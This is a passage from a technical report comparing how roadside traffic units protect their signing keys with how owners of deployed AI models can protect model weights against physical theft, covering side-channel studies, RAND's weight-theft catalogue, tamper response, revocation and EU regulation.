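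Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, say that nobody has yet used emissions or power draw to recover all the layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They simulated an attacker who gets perfect, noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover a key of AES, the standard cipher, but 5,000 to make a working copy of an eight-layer image model and 20,000 for an 11-layer model. For a 21-layer model, 200,000 were not enough. Even a small amount of noise could require a hundred times as many measurements. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed more than ten million.

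Rounding causes part of the difficulty. The chip multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, but it keeps only a limited number of digits. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 that the chip can store is 8.0078125. If the total is 8, adding either 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8. An attacker who measures that step can't tell the two apart, so several different weights look equally likely.

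An image model's purpose also makes the attack harder. The model reduces thousands of varied pixels to a label such as "lorry", discarding information as it goes. The numbers in its deeper layers therefore vary less from one picture to the next, and the attack depends on that variation. A cipher is easier to attack in this respect because it is designed to scramble its data thoroughly.

A thief doesn't need every digit of the weights, however. A model with slightly wrong weights may recognise lorries just as well, whereas a cipher key with one wrong bit is useless. The figures for the eight-layer and 11-layer models are for such approximate copies. Copying even a simple model exactly could take more than 150,000 noise-free measurements.

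Horvath and colleagues raise the possibility that a thief could have much less to recover. Many companies start from a freely available model and adjust only a small set of additional weights, so a thief who has the free model needs only those weights. But companies often spread them through many layers, and Qaiss and colleagues found recovery hardest in the deeper layers.

A device's emissions may put its user at more risk than the model's owner. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. The model was a free download, so its weights weren't secret. The researchers could tell with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression", the model was writing. For words outside their training set, their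 first 100 guesses from a vocabulary of about 128,000 included the right word in 67% of cases. They could also reconstruct the general meaning of the user's request.

The processor ran at a fixed speed and the model was instructed to give two-word replies, which made the attack easier. A real conversation would be harder to read. Still, a hospital that runs its own model for privacy should consider who can get close to the machine.

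The emission studies took far more effort than Naskar's test and recovered far less. An attacker with administrator rights has little reason to measure emissions. Emissions become important when the manufacturer has secured everything else well, and a model protected that well is likely to be valuable enough to justify the effort.

### Data centres and customers' servers

The largest models mostly run in data centres, where an attacker would first have to get into the building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal the weights of such models, in nine categories. The list draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and on published cases of attacks on other computer systems.

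Seven of the 38 attacks in RAND's catalogue involve unauthorised physical access: reaching a sensitive machine directly, planting a portable device, getting past entry controls, breaking a machine's hardware protection, reaching devices at other locations, an armed break-in, and a military takeover. RAND lists attacks through emissions separately, and counting them brings the total to eight, about a fifth of the catalogue. Most of the others involve software flaws, stolen passwords, suppliers, or people the attacker bribes or threatens.

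The experts scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. The classes range from opportunistic criminals to nation-state operations with very large resources, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The third class includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Eight of the 38 routes seemed infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest.

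RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the matching class of attacker. Level 1 corresponds to the ordinary precautions of an average technology company. Level 5 should hold against the most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority for them.

The scores for physical routes deserve less confidence than the rest. The experts largely agreed about software attacks, but their answers on physical access varied widely, and emissions were among the most disputed routes. They also agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND averaged these opinions, so a middling score may mean that one expert thought a route easy and another thought it nearly impossible.

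RAND hasn't published a general revision of this catalogue, as far as the public record shows, but others have built on it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is the first version of a standard for the top level. It concentrates on measures that organisations must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. In July 2026 RAND extended its method from weights to the know-how behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 routes to that know-how, again with nine categories and five levels. Someone can give away a training method in a short conversation, so protecting know-how takes more than guarding machines.

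The 2024 catalogue fits customer-owned servers less well than data centres. RAND does list installation on a customer's premises as one of five settings in which weights need protection, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI’s intelligence*. But the catalogue treats direct physical access as an intrusion, whereas a customer's technicians are allowed in the server room. It also assumes that a model takes up terabytes of storage, which makes copying slower and easier to notice, but many models for cameras and phones would fit on a memory stick.

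A later list of controls from RAND has the same limits. Only two of its 19 measures for protecting weights are physical: restricting entry to sensitive areas, and using badges, guards and surveillance. On a customer's premises the customer runs both, so the model's owner can't rely on them if the customer is the threat. Another measure is to store weights on "secure servers, not local devices", which a company can't do if it puts its model in a camera or a car.

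The top levels of protection would be hard to reach on someone else's premises. A hospital, for example, won't rebuild its server room to resist a foreign intelligence service just to run a licensed model. If a model needs that much protection, the owner probably has to keep it in its own buildings and let customers send it questions over a network.

### Thefts on record

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone stealing a model's weights by gaining physical access to the machine that ran it. Researchers have taken weights from devices in their possession, but they did so to show it was possible.

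RAND mentions one known leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In 2023, someone put a Meta model online after Meta had shared it with outside researchers. In early 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Neither leak required anyone to force open a machine. The Mistral leak is close to the risk on a customer-owned server.

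The absence of recorded thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief may also take a model unintentionally, as perhaps happened in Winona. But thieves have often had little need to steal hardware for its weights, because good models are available for free and many phone apps include the model in the download.

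## Where do the two threat models agree and differ?

The two threat models agree most closely on who can reach the hardware. Passers-by can reach a camera on a pole just as they can reach an RSU, and in both fields the easiest machine to attack is one's own. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (2020), which covers traffic lights that adjust to connected cars, notes that attacking the signals directly means opening the cabinet and plugging in, or getting into the traffic centre. It describes sending false data from a car as much more achievable, because attackers can do as they like with their own cars. A hospital with a licensed model on its server can likewise do as it likes with that server.

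The differences begin with what is inside.

| | Roadside unit | Deployed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can touch the hardware | Passers-by, technicians, anyone with a cabinet key | Passers-by for a camera on a pole, the buyer of a device, the customer's staff for a server |
| What the attacker wants | Usually to break or sell the unit, possibly to send false messages | To sell the device, copy the model, change its answers or find inputs that fool it |
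| What secret the unit holds | Private keys | Weights, and the keys that decrypt them |
| Whether the owner can replace it | Yes, and the old key becomes useless once cars reject it | The owner can install new weights, but a stolen copy still runs |
| How many units share it | One, if each unit generates its own keys | Often every unit of the same product |
| What an outage costs | A warning, while the lamps still work | Anything from an uncounted lorry to a missed medical alarm |
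| How soon the owner notices | Quickly if the unit is missing, later or never if someone copied a key | Quickly if the unit is missing, perhaps never if someone copied the weights |

An RSU outage would be more disruptive if cars came to depend on RSUs. McManus and Heaslip (2022), in *The Impact of Cyberattacks on Efficient Operations of CAVs*, simulated 18 junctions where RSUs gave fully automated cars their turns to cross. They attacked one, six or 12 of the units, and in the worst cases the average car's delay rose by more than 20%. The simulated cars had no radar or other sensors to fall back on, so the figure is pessimistic even for a future in which cars depend on RSUs.

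A traffic centre that relies on its RSUs to report their own problems may also miss an outage while it is happening. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) reports field tests on real RSUs in which false satellite signals degraded the service until it failed, and the system didn't detect the attack.

### An RSU that is gone for one night

If someone takes an RSU off its pole at midnight and puts it back before the morning rush, the traffic centre's records will have a gap of a few hours, which looks much like a power cut.

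An attacker gets little from a unit that follows ISO/TC 204's *Edge (E) Device Security Patterns*. The guidance calls for non-exportable private keys and an RSU that erases its keys when someone unexpectedly opens the cabinet. To see what a loss would mean, suppose both defences fail and the attacker copies everything.

The RSU has two kinds of key worth copying. It uses an enrolment key to identify itself to the credential authority when it requests further certificates. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018), the design paper for the American system, compares the enrolment certificate to a passport. The RSU signs its broadcasts with separate signing keys, each with its own short-lived certificate.

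An attacker who has copied the signing key can set up a false RSU whose messages cars will accept. According to the Connected Vehicle Pooled Fund Study (2022), a joint research programme of road agencies, RSUs sign the signal timing and the position corrections. Some agencies sign the map elsewhere, in which case this key may not be enough to forge it. But false timing alone could make a car treat a red light as green, and the driver would get no warning.

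Software can catch crude forgeries. *SECREDAS* (2023), a paper from a European project on connected driving, describes a check that detects when an intersection broadcasts green on every approach at once. An RSU that detects this warns nearby road users and tries to switch the lamps to flashing. In the overnight example, the check would have to run in the cars or in another RSU, since the attacker controls the broadcasting RSU. It would also miss a forgery whose signals were consistent with each other.

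Brecht and colleagues cite an unpublished risk assessment of warnings sent between cars, which found that the main danger of false messages was that drivers would switch the system off after too many false alarms. It found no direct risk to life, because the system only advises a driver who can still see the road. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a car that brakes or starts moving because of a message.

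The road agency can stop the attacker from forging messages, although this may take a while. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025), a draft policy from an association of car and telecoms companies, requires the authority to revoke certificates when a unit or key is lost or may have been compromised. An RSU's signing certificate lasts a week, plus an hour of overlap with the next one, so if the attacker copied only the current key, it stops working within about a week even if nobody revokes the certificate.

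However, the draft also lets an RSU store up to three years' worth of certificates in advance, or about 156. An attacker who copied all the matching keys could use one after another until cars received a revocation list that included the unit. The draft requires a new list only once a month, so the first few certificates might expire before the list reached anyone. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes a worse problem in Europe, where the authority refuses new certificates to a compromised unit but leaves the old ones valid until they expire.

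Issuing new credentials is quicker. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a South Korean certificate provider, normally allows up to five days to issue a new enrolment certificate and up to 15 minutes to issue a new signing certificate. The junction can then broadcast again under a key that the attacker doesn't have.

But the agency has to replace the unit or reinstall its software first, because if the attacker altered the software overnight, the new key would go into a machine the attacker still controls. The agency also has to suspect tampering. If it treats the gap as a power cut, the RSU will keep collecting certificates every week, and the attacker may be able to do the same with the copied enrolment key.

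### A camera that is gone for one night

If an attacker removes a roadside camera, copies the weights of its proprietary vehicle-recognition model and puts the camera back, it will still recognise vehicles as well as before.

Even if the company finds out at once, it can do much less than the road agency. It can revoke the camera's credentials, replace the camera and encrypt the next update with a new key, but the attacker can still run the copy on another machine without the credentials, the camera or the update. Oesch and colleagues write that revocation can cut off future keys and updates but "cannot recall weights already extracted".

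Copying a model's weights does wider damage than stealing a roadside unit's key, because the weights help the attacker fool every other camera that runs the same model. The key belongs to one unit, and the authority can revoke it without affecting units at other junctions.

The company could train a different model and install it everywhere. This would be expensive and might not fully solve even the problem of deceptive images, because an image made to fool one model often fools another trained separately. Anyone who had the old copy could still use it to recognise lorries.

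### Why one loss ends and the other does not

A stolen signing key is useful only while cars accept its signatures, and the credential authority can make it useless by withdrawing that acceptance. An attacker who steals model weights can run the model without anyone's acceptance, and the owner can't change what a copy does on someone else's machine.

The key that decrypts the weights is closer to a signing key, because the owner can replace it. But the new key protects only files that the owner encrypts with it. It does not protect an older file if the attacker has the old key or has already decrypted the file.

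This difference arises because roadside security mainly protects the truth of messages, while security for a proprietary model mainly protects the secrecy of its weights. A false message does harm while people believe it, and the harm can be permanent if the message contributes to a crash, but the agency can stop further false messages. Once someone has copied the weights, the owner can't make them secret again.

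The two threat models partly overlap, because a deployed model can also lose integrity. If the attacker returns the camera with weights altered so that it overlooks certain vehicles, the owner can reinstall the approved version and the harm ends, much as it does for an RSU. Detecting the change may be harder than reversing it. Oesch and colleagues suggest sending devices test inputs with known correct outputs, although a compromised device might detect the tests and return the correct outputs. The tests can't detect copying, because copying a model doesn't change its outputs.

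Road operators also hold some data that they can't make secret again. Several in Europe process road users' locations, for instance to adjust traffic lights in Flanders and the Netherlands. Wille, Skytterholm and Meland (2025), in *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, warn that a location can be enough to identify someone, because people travel so regularly. If a thief copies a month of somebody's journeys, a new certificate won't help. The American credential system is therefore designed to prevent such records from forming. Brecht and colleagues divide it among separate organisations, so that at least two would have to collude to learn much about a car's movements. Leaving less to steal in this way may be more useful to a model's owner than revocation.

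Weights also lose value as better models appear. Anyone can now download a better model than the one that leaked from Meta in 2023, so a thief who copies a model today may have only a year or two to profit from it. Nobody sets this date in advance, as they do when a certificate is issued. A specialised model with few competitors could stay valuable for much longer. An old copy also remains useful for finding deceptive images as long as the cameras on the road run the same model, which could be many years if nobody updates them.

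### What jamming corresponds to

Jamming an RSU's safety radio stops it from transmitting, which is its main job. But a camera that runs the model on the device can keep recognising vehicles without a network. The equivalent attack on the camera is to block the link that carries the owner's renewals, updates and revocations. Microsoft warns that disconnected systems can't rely on live instructions from the cloud and must check and enforce the rules locally.

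The attackers may also have opposite motives. Someone who jams a safety radio wants to stop a service, whereas a customer whose licence has ended may want to keep the model running, and so has a reason to block the shutdown order. The customer doesn't need a radio jammer, because the server is on their own network and they can unplug a cable.

If the model runs on a lease, blocking the link no longer helps this customer, because the model's permission to run expires unless it is renewed. But the lease also lets an outsider shut the device down by blocking the link until that permission expires. Oesch and colleagues point out that interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack, and they want owners to define what a disconnected device may keep doing.

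Road agencies face the same choice with certificates. An RSU that collects a new one every week will have no valid certificate to sign with if it is offline for longer than a week. Storing three years' worth prevents this, but lets a thief steal them all. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) suggests that vehicles could contact the authority once or a few times a day, which would leave a thief much less time. Brecht and colleagues considered replacing revocation lists with frequent contact, but doubted that vehicles would be connected often enough.

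As a compromise, 5GAA's draft lets the unit store its certificates in advance but not use them until the authority sends an activation code. If the unit is stolen, the authority can withhold the next code. Encrypting a model and withholding its key works in a similar way, but only until the owner first unlocks the model. Someone who copies the decrypted weights at that point can use them without a key.

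### Three tests for a roadside defence

These differences suggest three questions to ask of any roadside defence before relying on it to protect weights.

Whether a defence carries over depends partly on the size of the secret. A small chip can hold a signing key and do all the work that involves it, but model weights may be far too large for that.

A lock keeps strangers away from an RSU, but it doesn't protect a model's owner from a hospital that owns the machine and holds the key. This matters less for a company's own camera on its own pole, where the likely attacker is a stranger.

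Revocation still helps after someone has copied a signing key, but after someone has copied a model's weights, it only keeps the thief from getting the next version. A defence that doesn't help after the first copy can still be worth having if it makes that copy harder to get. It has to work on every unit that holds the same weights, though, because an attacker who can buy or steal any of a thousand cameras will choose the one with the weakest protection.

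## Does tamper detection work for hardware that runs AI models?

An owner can't recall copied weights, so the best time to act is while an attacker is still opening the case. Tamper response is designed to act then, and it works well for a signing key that stays inside one chip. Weights are harder to protect this way because a machine has to keep moving them between memory and processor to run the model.

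### Four levels of physical protection

The American standard for security modules, FIPS 140-3, takes its technical requirements from the international ISO/IEC 19790. Both grade physical protection in four levels.

| Level | Physical protection | What happens when someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts and casing | Nothing |
| 2 | An opaque casing with seals, a coating that shows damage, or locks that are hard to pick | The intruder leaves marks for an inspector to find |
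| 3 | A strong casing or hard resin, with sensors on any removable cover or door | Opening a cover erases the unprotected keys |
| 4 | A sensing envelope around the whole module | Breaking through from any side erases the keys |

Drilling through the wall of a level 3 module might avoid the sensor on its cover, although the casing should be strong enough that drilling probably wrecks the module. At level 4, the envelope is typically a layer of fine conducting tracks, and a drill breaks or short-circuits one of them. Attackers also use abnormal voltage and temperature to make chips misbehave, and level 4 modules must have sensors to detect both. At level 3, the manufacturer can instead show by testing that the module withstands such conditions.

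A level applies only to the module, whose boundary the manufacturer defines. An RSU with a level 3 chip may still have a case that opens with a screwdriver.

Even certified products can have gaps in their tamper detection. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two card-payment terminals that were common in British shops and had passed security evaluations. With cheap equipment, they could record card details and PINs without setting off the tamper protection, because the sensors didn't cover the connection that carried the card's data. A machine that runs a model has a similar weak point wherever unencrypted weights pass between memory and processor.

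### What a road agency can ask for

The American standard for roadside units treats the security module and the unit's case separately. In their April 2021 draft, AASHTO, ITE and NEMA want the module to destroy its message-signing keys automatically when it detects tampering, and they warn that the credential authority may require level 3.

The requirements for the case of a roadside unit (RSU) are less strict. It must have sunlight-resistant tape or sealing wax across the places where someone could get in, so that tampering is visible. If the RSU is inside a traffic cabinet, the seals can go on the cabinet instead. Filling and sealing unused ports is optional, and so is detecting that someone opened the case while the unit had no power. After detecting such an opening, an RSU with this second option resets itself to factory settings when it next starts, and erases its private keys and the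 certificates that identify it.

That second option matters for theft, because a thief who takes an RSU off its pole normally has to unplug it. But the draft is deliberately broad enough that a very simple unit can conform, so each agency has to require the options it wants in its own contract. A later version, *Draft RSU Standard*, keeps the same mandatory and optional items. According to ITE's *RSU Standardization*, the final standard was published in November 2021 and amended in September 2022. A buyer should check the tamper clauses in whichever edition the contract names.

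The international guidance is stricter. ISO/TC 204 calls for every field device that stores credentials to have tamper sensors and to erase its cryptographic keys automatically. In its example, the unexpected opening of a roadside cabinet makes the RSU erase its keys, even if nobody has touched the RSU. But technicians open cabinets to replace fuses, so the RSU needs some way to distinguish an expected opening from an intrusion. If the cabinet's lock takes one of the easily obtained keys that the federal security template mentions, anyone with that key can trigger the erasure.

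AASHTO, ITE and NEMA say their priority is protecting the secrets inside the module, and that the rest of the hardware may not need the same protection. This makes sense for an RSU, whose most valuable secret never has to leave the module. It makes much less sense for a camera that runs a proprietary model, because the weights are in the ordinary memory and processor outside the module. A camera that met only the RSU draft's minimum would have strong protection for its identity, but only a strip of tape to protect the model.

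### From an opened case to an erased key

Tamper response depends on sensors, and ISO/TC 204 mentions switches, mesh layers, accelerometers and detectors for abnormal voltage. All of them detect physical interference, so none would detect a hospital administrator who logs in and copies the weights from memory, or an attacker who measures emissions from outside the case. They don't help against network intruders either. Oesch and colleagues cite the security company Verkada, which had neglected basic precautions such as strong passwords. In 2021 hackers got into 150,000 customers' live cameras, and a tamper switch on every camera would not have stopped them.

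The sensor also needs backup power, because otherwise an attacker could defeat it by unplugging the unit. Many security modules therefore have their own battery. Under the RSU draft's optional protection, by contrast, the unit only has to register that someone opened it and can erase the keys at the next start. The keys stay in place until then, so an attacker can remove a storage chip and read it on other equipment without ever starting the unit. This does little harm if the keys are in a security module that protects itself, but if a manufacturer has left the key to the weights in ordinary storage, the attacker gets both the encrypted weights and the key that decrypts them.

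A separate circuit is safer than the main operating system for deciding whether the sensor's signal means an attack, because an attacker who controls the operating system can ignore the alarm. But the circuit has to tolerate outdoor conditions on a pole. The RSU draft requires a unit to work from −34 to +74 °C, while the temperature changes by up to 17 °C an hour, and to withstand vibration. Temperature sensors and accelerometers set for a quiet office would trigger a wipe in ordinary bad weather. Running a model also makes the processor's power draw jump whenever it starts or finishes a piece of work. The voltage detector has to distinguish those jumps from the brief disturbances that researchers used to break into Tesla's driving computers.

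A model differs most from a signing key in how it can be erased. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, and a small circuit can destroy it almost instantly. If the stored weights are encrypted and no other copy of the key is within reach, destroying the key makes the weights useless, however large the file is. Tamper response is therefore a good defence for a device that is switched off, such as a camera in a thief's van.

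Erasing the key while the model is running leaves the decrypted weights in working memory, but the device could overwrite them. A model with a billion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 gigabytes. If the memory can accept 50 gigabytes a second, overwriting it takes at least 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 seconds. A device that draws 15 watts would use about 0.6 joules in that time, which a modest capacitor can supply. A server that draws 5,000 watts and needs a tenth of a second would use 500 joules, which calls for a much larger reserve. Model size is therefore a smaller obstacle than the need for the processor and memory to still have power and carry out the erase command. A security module can destroy its key on its own.

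Cutting the power instead is simpler but less certain to erase the weights, because memory chips lose their contents gradually, and more slowly when cold. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman and colleagues recovered encryption keys from laptop memory after the power was cut, in some tests by cooling the chips first. Weights in the same kind of memory would be exposed in the same way. Some processors avoid the problem by encrypting working memory with a key kept inside the processor, and a later section considers how well this works.

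After erasing its keys, the unit should report what happened. ISO/TC 204 says the unit should record the event in memory that survives power loss and alert the operator as soon as it detects tampering. The attacker may have cut the cable before the alert could be sent, so the operator has to treat unexplained silence as a possible sign of tampering. For an RSU, the report is the cue to revoke its credentials. A model's owner also needs to know whether the erasure finished before anyone could have copied the weights. If it didn't, the owner has to assume that a copy exists.

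The last stage is reprovisioning, or giving the unit new keys. A wiped RSU can't prove its identity. An administrator has to put it into a special set-up mode, load the certificates it should trust and enrol it with the credential authority again, which can take up to five days at the South Korean provider mentioned earlier. AASHTO, ITE and NEMA note that it may be desirable to keep the network settings through a factory reset, because without them a technician might have to visit the unit just to reconnect it. Under the draft, a new RSU prompts its first user to replace the default password. If a reset restores that password, the first user may be the intruder standing beside the unit. This is another reason to reinstall the software before issuing new keys.

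A wiped camera may be quicker to restore, because its storage still holds the encrypted weights and the owner only has to send a new copy of the key. But if the owner's system sends the key automatically, the attacker can wait for it. Someone therefore has to check the unit for added hardware first, and for a customer-owned server, the person best placed to check may work for the customer.

### Tamper protection on AI hardware

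The most mature examples are FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture, for instance to run a particular neural network. Some erase their keys when on-chip sensors detect tampering. According to Oesch and colleagues, other protections include encrypting and authenticating the chip's configuration file and disabling the functions that let someone read the configuration back.

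These protections cover a model only if the weights are part of that configuration. A larger model has to load its weights from separate memory, where they need protection of their own. A serious flaw in two older product lines from the manufacturer Xilinx also allowed an attack called Starbleed to break both the secrecy and the authenticity of their configuration files. The attacker needed access only to the chip's configuration interface. Newer lines may not share the flaw, and Oesch and colleagues conclude that buyers should judge each platform separately.

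Servers have little tamper detection. Many business servers can be fitted with a switch that detects when someone opens the lid, but it usually just adds an entry to a log. Since the late 1990s, IBM has sold cryptographic cards that enclose a working computer in a level 4 tamper-sensing envelope. Heat makes it difficult to do the same for AI servers. A security card draws a few tens of watts, while a modern data-centre accelerator can draw a kilowatt or more and needs a strong flow of air or liquid, and a probe could enter through any opening made for cooling.

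Two research prototypes aim to protect a larger volume, though neither was designed specifically for AI. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat and colleagues put antennas inside a rack server and measured how radio waves bounced around in it. They could detect a thin metal needle pushed through the case because it changed the pattern. Changes in the surroundings also altered the signal, so the system has to distinguish them from tampering. In *Can't Touch This* (2022), Götte and Scheuermann spin a fairly coarse sensing mesh around the protected computer at high speed, which makes it very hard to tamper with the mesh unnoticed. Sensors detect any attempt to stop the rotation. A university electronics laboratory could build their design from standard parts.

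The most direct proposal for AI accelerators is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues. Their design puts an accelerator in a secure enclosure with a second processor that monitors how the accelerator is used. It is mainly meant to let governments or companies verify promises about AI development without revealing secrets, but an enclosure that could do this would also make model weights harder to steal. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by states with good laboratories, which is much harder than withstanding a thief with a stolen camera. No mainstream accelerator on sale appears to have an enclosure of this kind.

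Tamper response is currently sold for small devices, but the owner of a model on a customer's server is mostly limited to a lid switch and a security module for the keys.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker can also use tamper response to turn a device off. For example, Oesch and colleagues say an attacker might trigger the alarm on a satellite or a heart monitor to disable it at a critical moment.

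For much roadside equipment, the risk of someone deliberately triggering a tamper sensor adds little to the danger. Someone close enough to trigger the sensor on a camera can usually cut its cable or knock it down, as vandals in London and Cambridgeshire have done. Triggering the sensor is more worrying when it is easier than breaking the device, affects many devices at once, or causes damage that takes longer to repair. A disturbance on a shared power supply, for example, might set off every voltage detector connected to it. A cut detector cable is cheap to repair, but a roadside unit that has lost its enrolment key might be silent for days.

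One option is to match the response to the strength of the evidence of tampering. ISO/TC 204's two examples already do this to some extent. Opening the cabinet causes the keys to be erased, whereas the secure chip shuts down when it detects an abnormal voltage. After a single voltage dip, a camera could clear the running model from memory, send a report and wait for the owner's approval to continue. It would destroy its keys only if the sensing mesh broke or the dips continued.

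The limit on repeated dips matters a great deal. In the attack on Tesla's newer driving computer, about one attempt in 206 succeeded. Suppose a detector noticed every attempt and erased the key after the tenth. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the attacker would succeed with probability

1 − (205/206)^10 ≈ 0.05

or about one time in twenty. With a limit of 100 attempts, the figure rises to about 39%. The lower limit protects the weights better, but it also lets a saboteur wipe the device with ten disturbances. Even then, an attacker with 15 of the computers would have slightly better than even odds of breaking into at least one, and one is enough if they all hold the same weights.

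The other reply is to make losing the model safe. Traffic signals do this by returning to fixed timings when their detectors fail. A heart monitor could still sound an alarm when the pulse crosses a simple threshold, and a roadside camera could switch to a freely available model that recognises fewer kinds of vehicle but contains no secrets. Such a fallback removes much of what a saboteur stands to gain, so the manufacturer can make the tamper detector more sensitive. But an intruder may have tampered with the fallback too, so an opened device should mark its output as suspect until someone inspects the device.

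Tamper detection is harder to use in driver assistance, because a collision could trigger the accelerometer and wipe the computer just when the car needs to stop safely. It could also make the crash data unreadable. In the Florida crash described earlier, that recording was important evidence in court. Manufacturers can reduce the risk to the data by encrypting the weights and the recordings with separate keys and erasing only the key for the weights.

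### Technicians, false alarms and unread seals

Maintenance workers probably set off tamper sensors more often than anyone else. *RPM Nano Controller Replacement*, a service procedure from the American national laboratory PNNL for the radiation monitors that check passing vehicles and trains, includes steps to inform the system's operators and to disable the tamper switches. If the operators weren't informed, they couldn't distinguish a technician from an intruder who knows how to turn the switches off.

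The RSU draft likewise calls for a way for maintenance staff to reset a security module's tamper status after servicing it. Anyone with that ability can open a unit without leaving an alarm, so it needs as much protection as the keys. A road agency can give it to a few of its own employees. The owner of a model on a hospital's server has a harder choice, because the hospital's staff will sometimes need to replace a fan or a disk. If they can reset the sensor themselves, it no longer protects the weights from them. The owner could keep control by issuing a signed permission for each visit, valid for a few hours, and having the machine clear the weights from memory before anyone opens the lid. The hospital would then be without the model during the repair and would depend on the owner to restore it.

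False alarms become frequent in a large network. If each RSU at Maricopa County's 750 intersections gave one false alarm in ten years, the county would have 75 a year, or about one every five days. If real intruders opened one unit a year, only one alarm in 76 would be genuine. Staff would soon get used to restoring the keys without investigating, and they might well do the same after a real intrusion. At the same rate, a company with 100,000 cameras would get 10,000 false alarms a year and would be under great pressure to send out new keys automatically.

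Tape and wax avoid these problems because they do nothing on their own. They reveal tampering only when someone inspects them, and on a busy road that can take a long time. The RSU draft requires status lights to be visible from the ground but doesn't require the same of seals, and checking the tape on a traffic-light arm may take a bucket truck and a closed lane. An attacker who copied a key could use it until the next inspection.

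Inspection also has to be done properly. *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment*, instructions from the security equipment maker Thales, tells customers to compare the serial number on each tamper-evident bag with one the company sent separately, so they can detect if an intruder has replaced the bag with an otherwise identical one. Without a separate record, an inspector can only confirm that there is a seal. Andrew Appel's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), a case study of New Jersey, which lacked good procedures, concluded that the state's use of seals had been "not at all effective".

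A road agency that finds a broken seal late can still revoke the device's key, but a model's owner learns only that someone may already have a copy of the model. A seal may deter a respectable customer who expects an inspection, but it won't stop a thief who never plans to return the device.

### What the EU will require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device. It came into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then have to meet the design requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later, although the reporting duty still covers them. An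 RSU that an agency installs in 2026 could therefore stay in use for a decade without meeting the design requirements.

A roadside unit, a roadside camera or a server that runs AI models would normally fall under the act. The act exempts products that EU vehicle-approval or medical-device law already covers, so it doesn't apply to a carmaker's built-in driving computer or to most heart monitors.

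The act requires manufacturers to assess a product's risks, including those of the place where people will use it, and to design it accordingly. Depending on that assessment, they must protect the confidentiality of stored data (for instance by encryption), guard programs and settings against unauthorised changes, limit how attackers can get in through external interfaces, and record relevant security events. The act doesn't require tamper sensors or a particular FIPS level. A manufacturer would find it hard to dismiss the risk of someone opening a camera on a street pole, but the same assessment might justify much less protection for a computer in a locked room.

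Chips and boxes sold specifically for their tamper resistance face stricter checks, generally by an independent body, while manufacturers of most other products can assess their own. A camera doesn't face the stricter checks just because it contains such a chip.

The act also requires manufacturers to protect a product's essential functions, including after an incident. A camera that erases its keys and shuts down whenever someone shakes the pole would protect its model weights well, but its manufacturer might have trouble showing that it meets this requirement. A fallback that works without the secret model would make compliance easier to show.

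## Is mutual authentication enough to decide which machine receives the weights?

Mutual authentication is not enough, because it identifies a machine without showing what software the machine is running. When a wiped camera or a hospital's new server requests the key that decrypts a model's weights, the model's owner can use mutual authentication to identify the machine before deciding whether to send the key. A credential authority can do the same when a roadside unit (RSU) requests a certificate. This keeps out unknown machines, but altered software on a genuine machine could copy the weights as soon as the machine decrypts them.

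### How an RSU gets its credentials

A new RSU and the credential authority have no way to recognise each other, so someone has to introduce them over a channel that both can trust. Brecht and colleagues call this bootstrapping and divide it into initialisation and enrolment. During initialisation, the RSU receives the certificates of the authorities whose signatures it should accept. During enrolment, it sends its device type and a public key to a configuration manager in a secure environment. The manager checks that the device type has passed certification, and an enrolment authority then issues the enrolment certificate.

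The draft standard for roadside units (RSUs) from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA also calls for the request to list the applications the RSU may run, such as signal timing, and the area it may serve, given as a circle or a rectangle. Only authorised staff may enrol an RSU that is already on the street, and they must use an encrypted connection that authenticates it.

The authority still needs a reason to believe the first request comes from a genuine device. *Comparison of Credential Management Systems Based on the Standards of IEEE, ETSI* (Chen, 2026) describes how three systems handle this. An American device signs its enrolment request with a pre-loaded private key, and the authority already has the matching public key. A European device signs with both its pre-loaded key and its new enrolment key, which proves that it holds the new one too. China's system can first set up a secure connection using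 the mobile network's authentication. All three depend on a secret put into the device earlier, so carelessness at the factory can undermine every later step.

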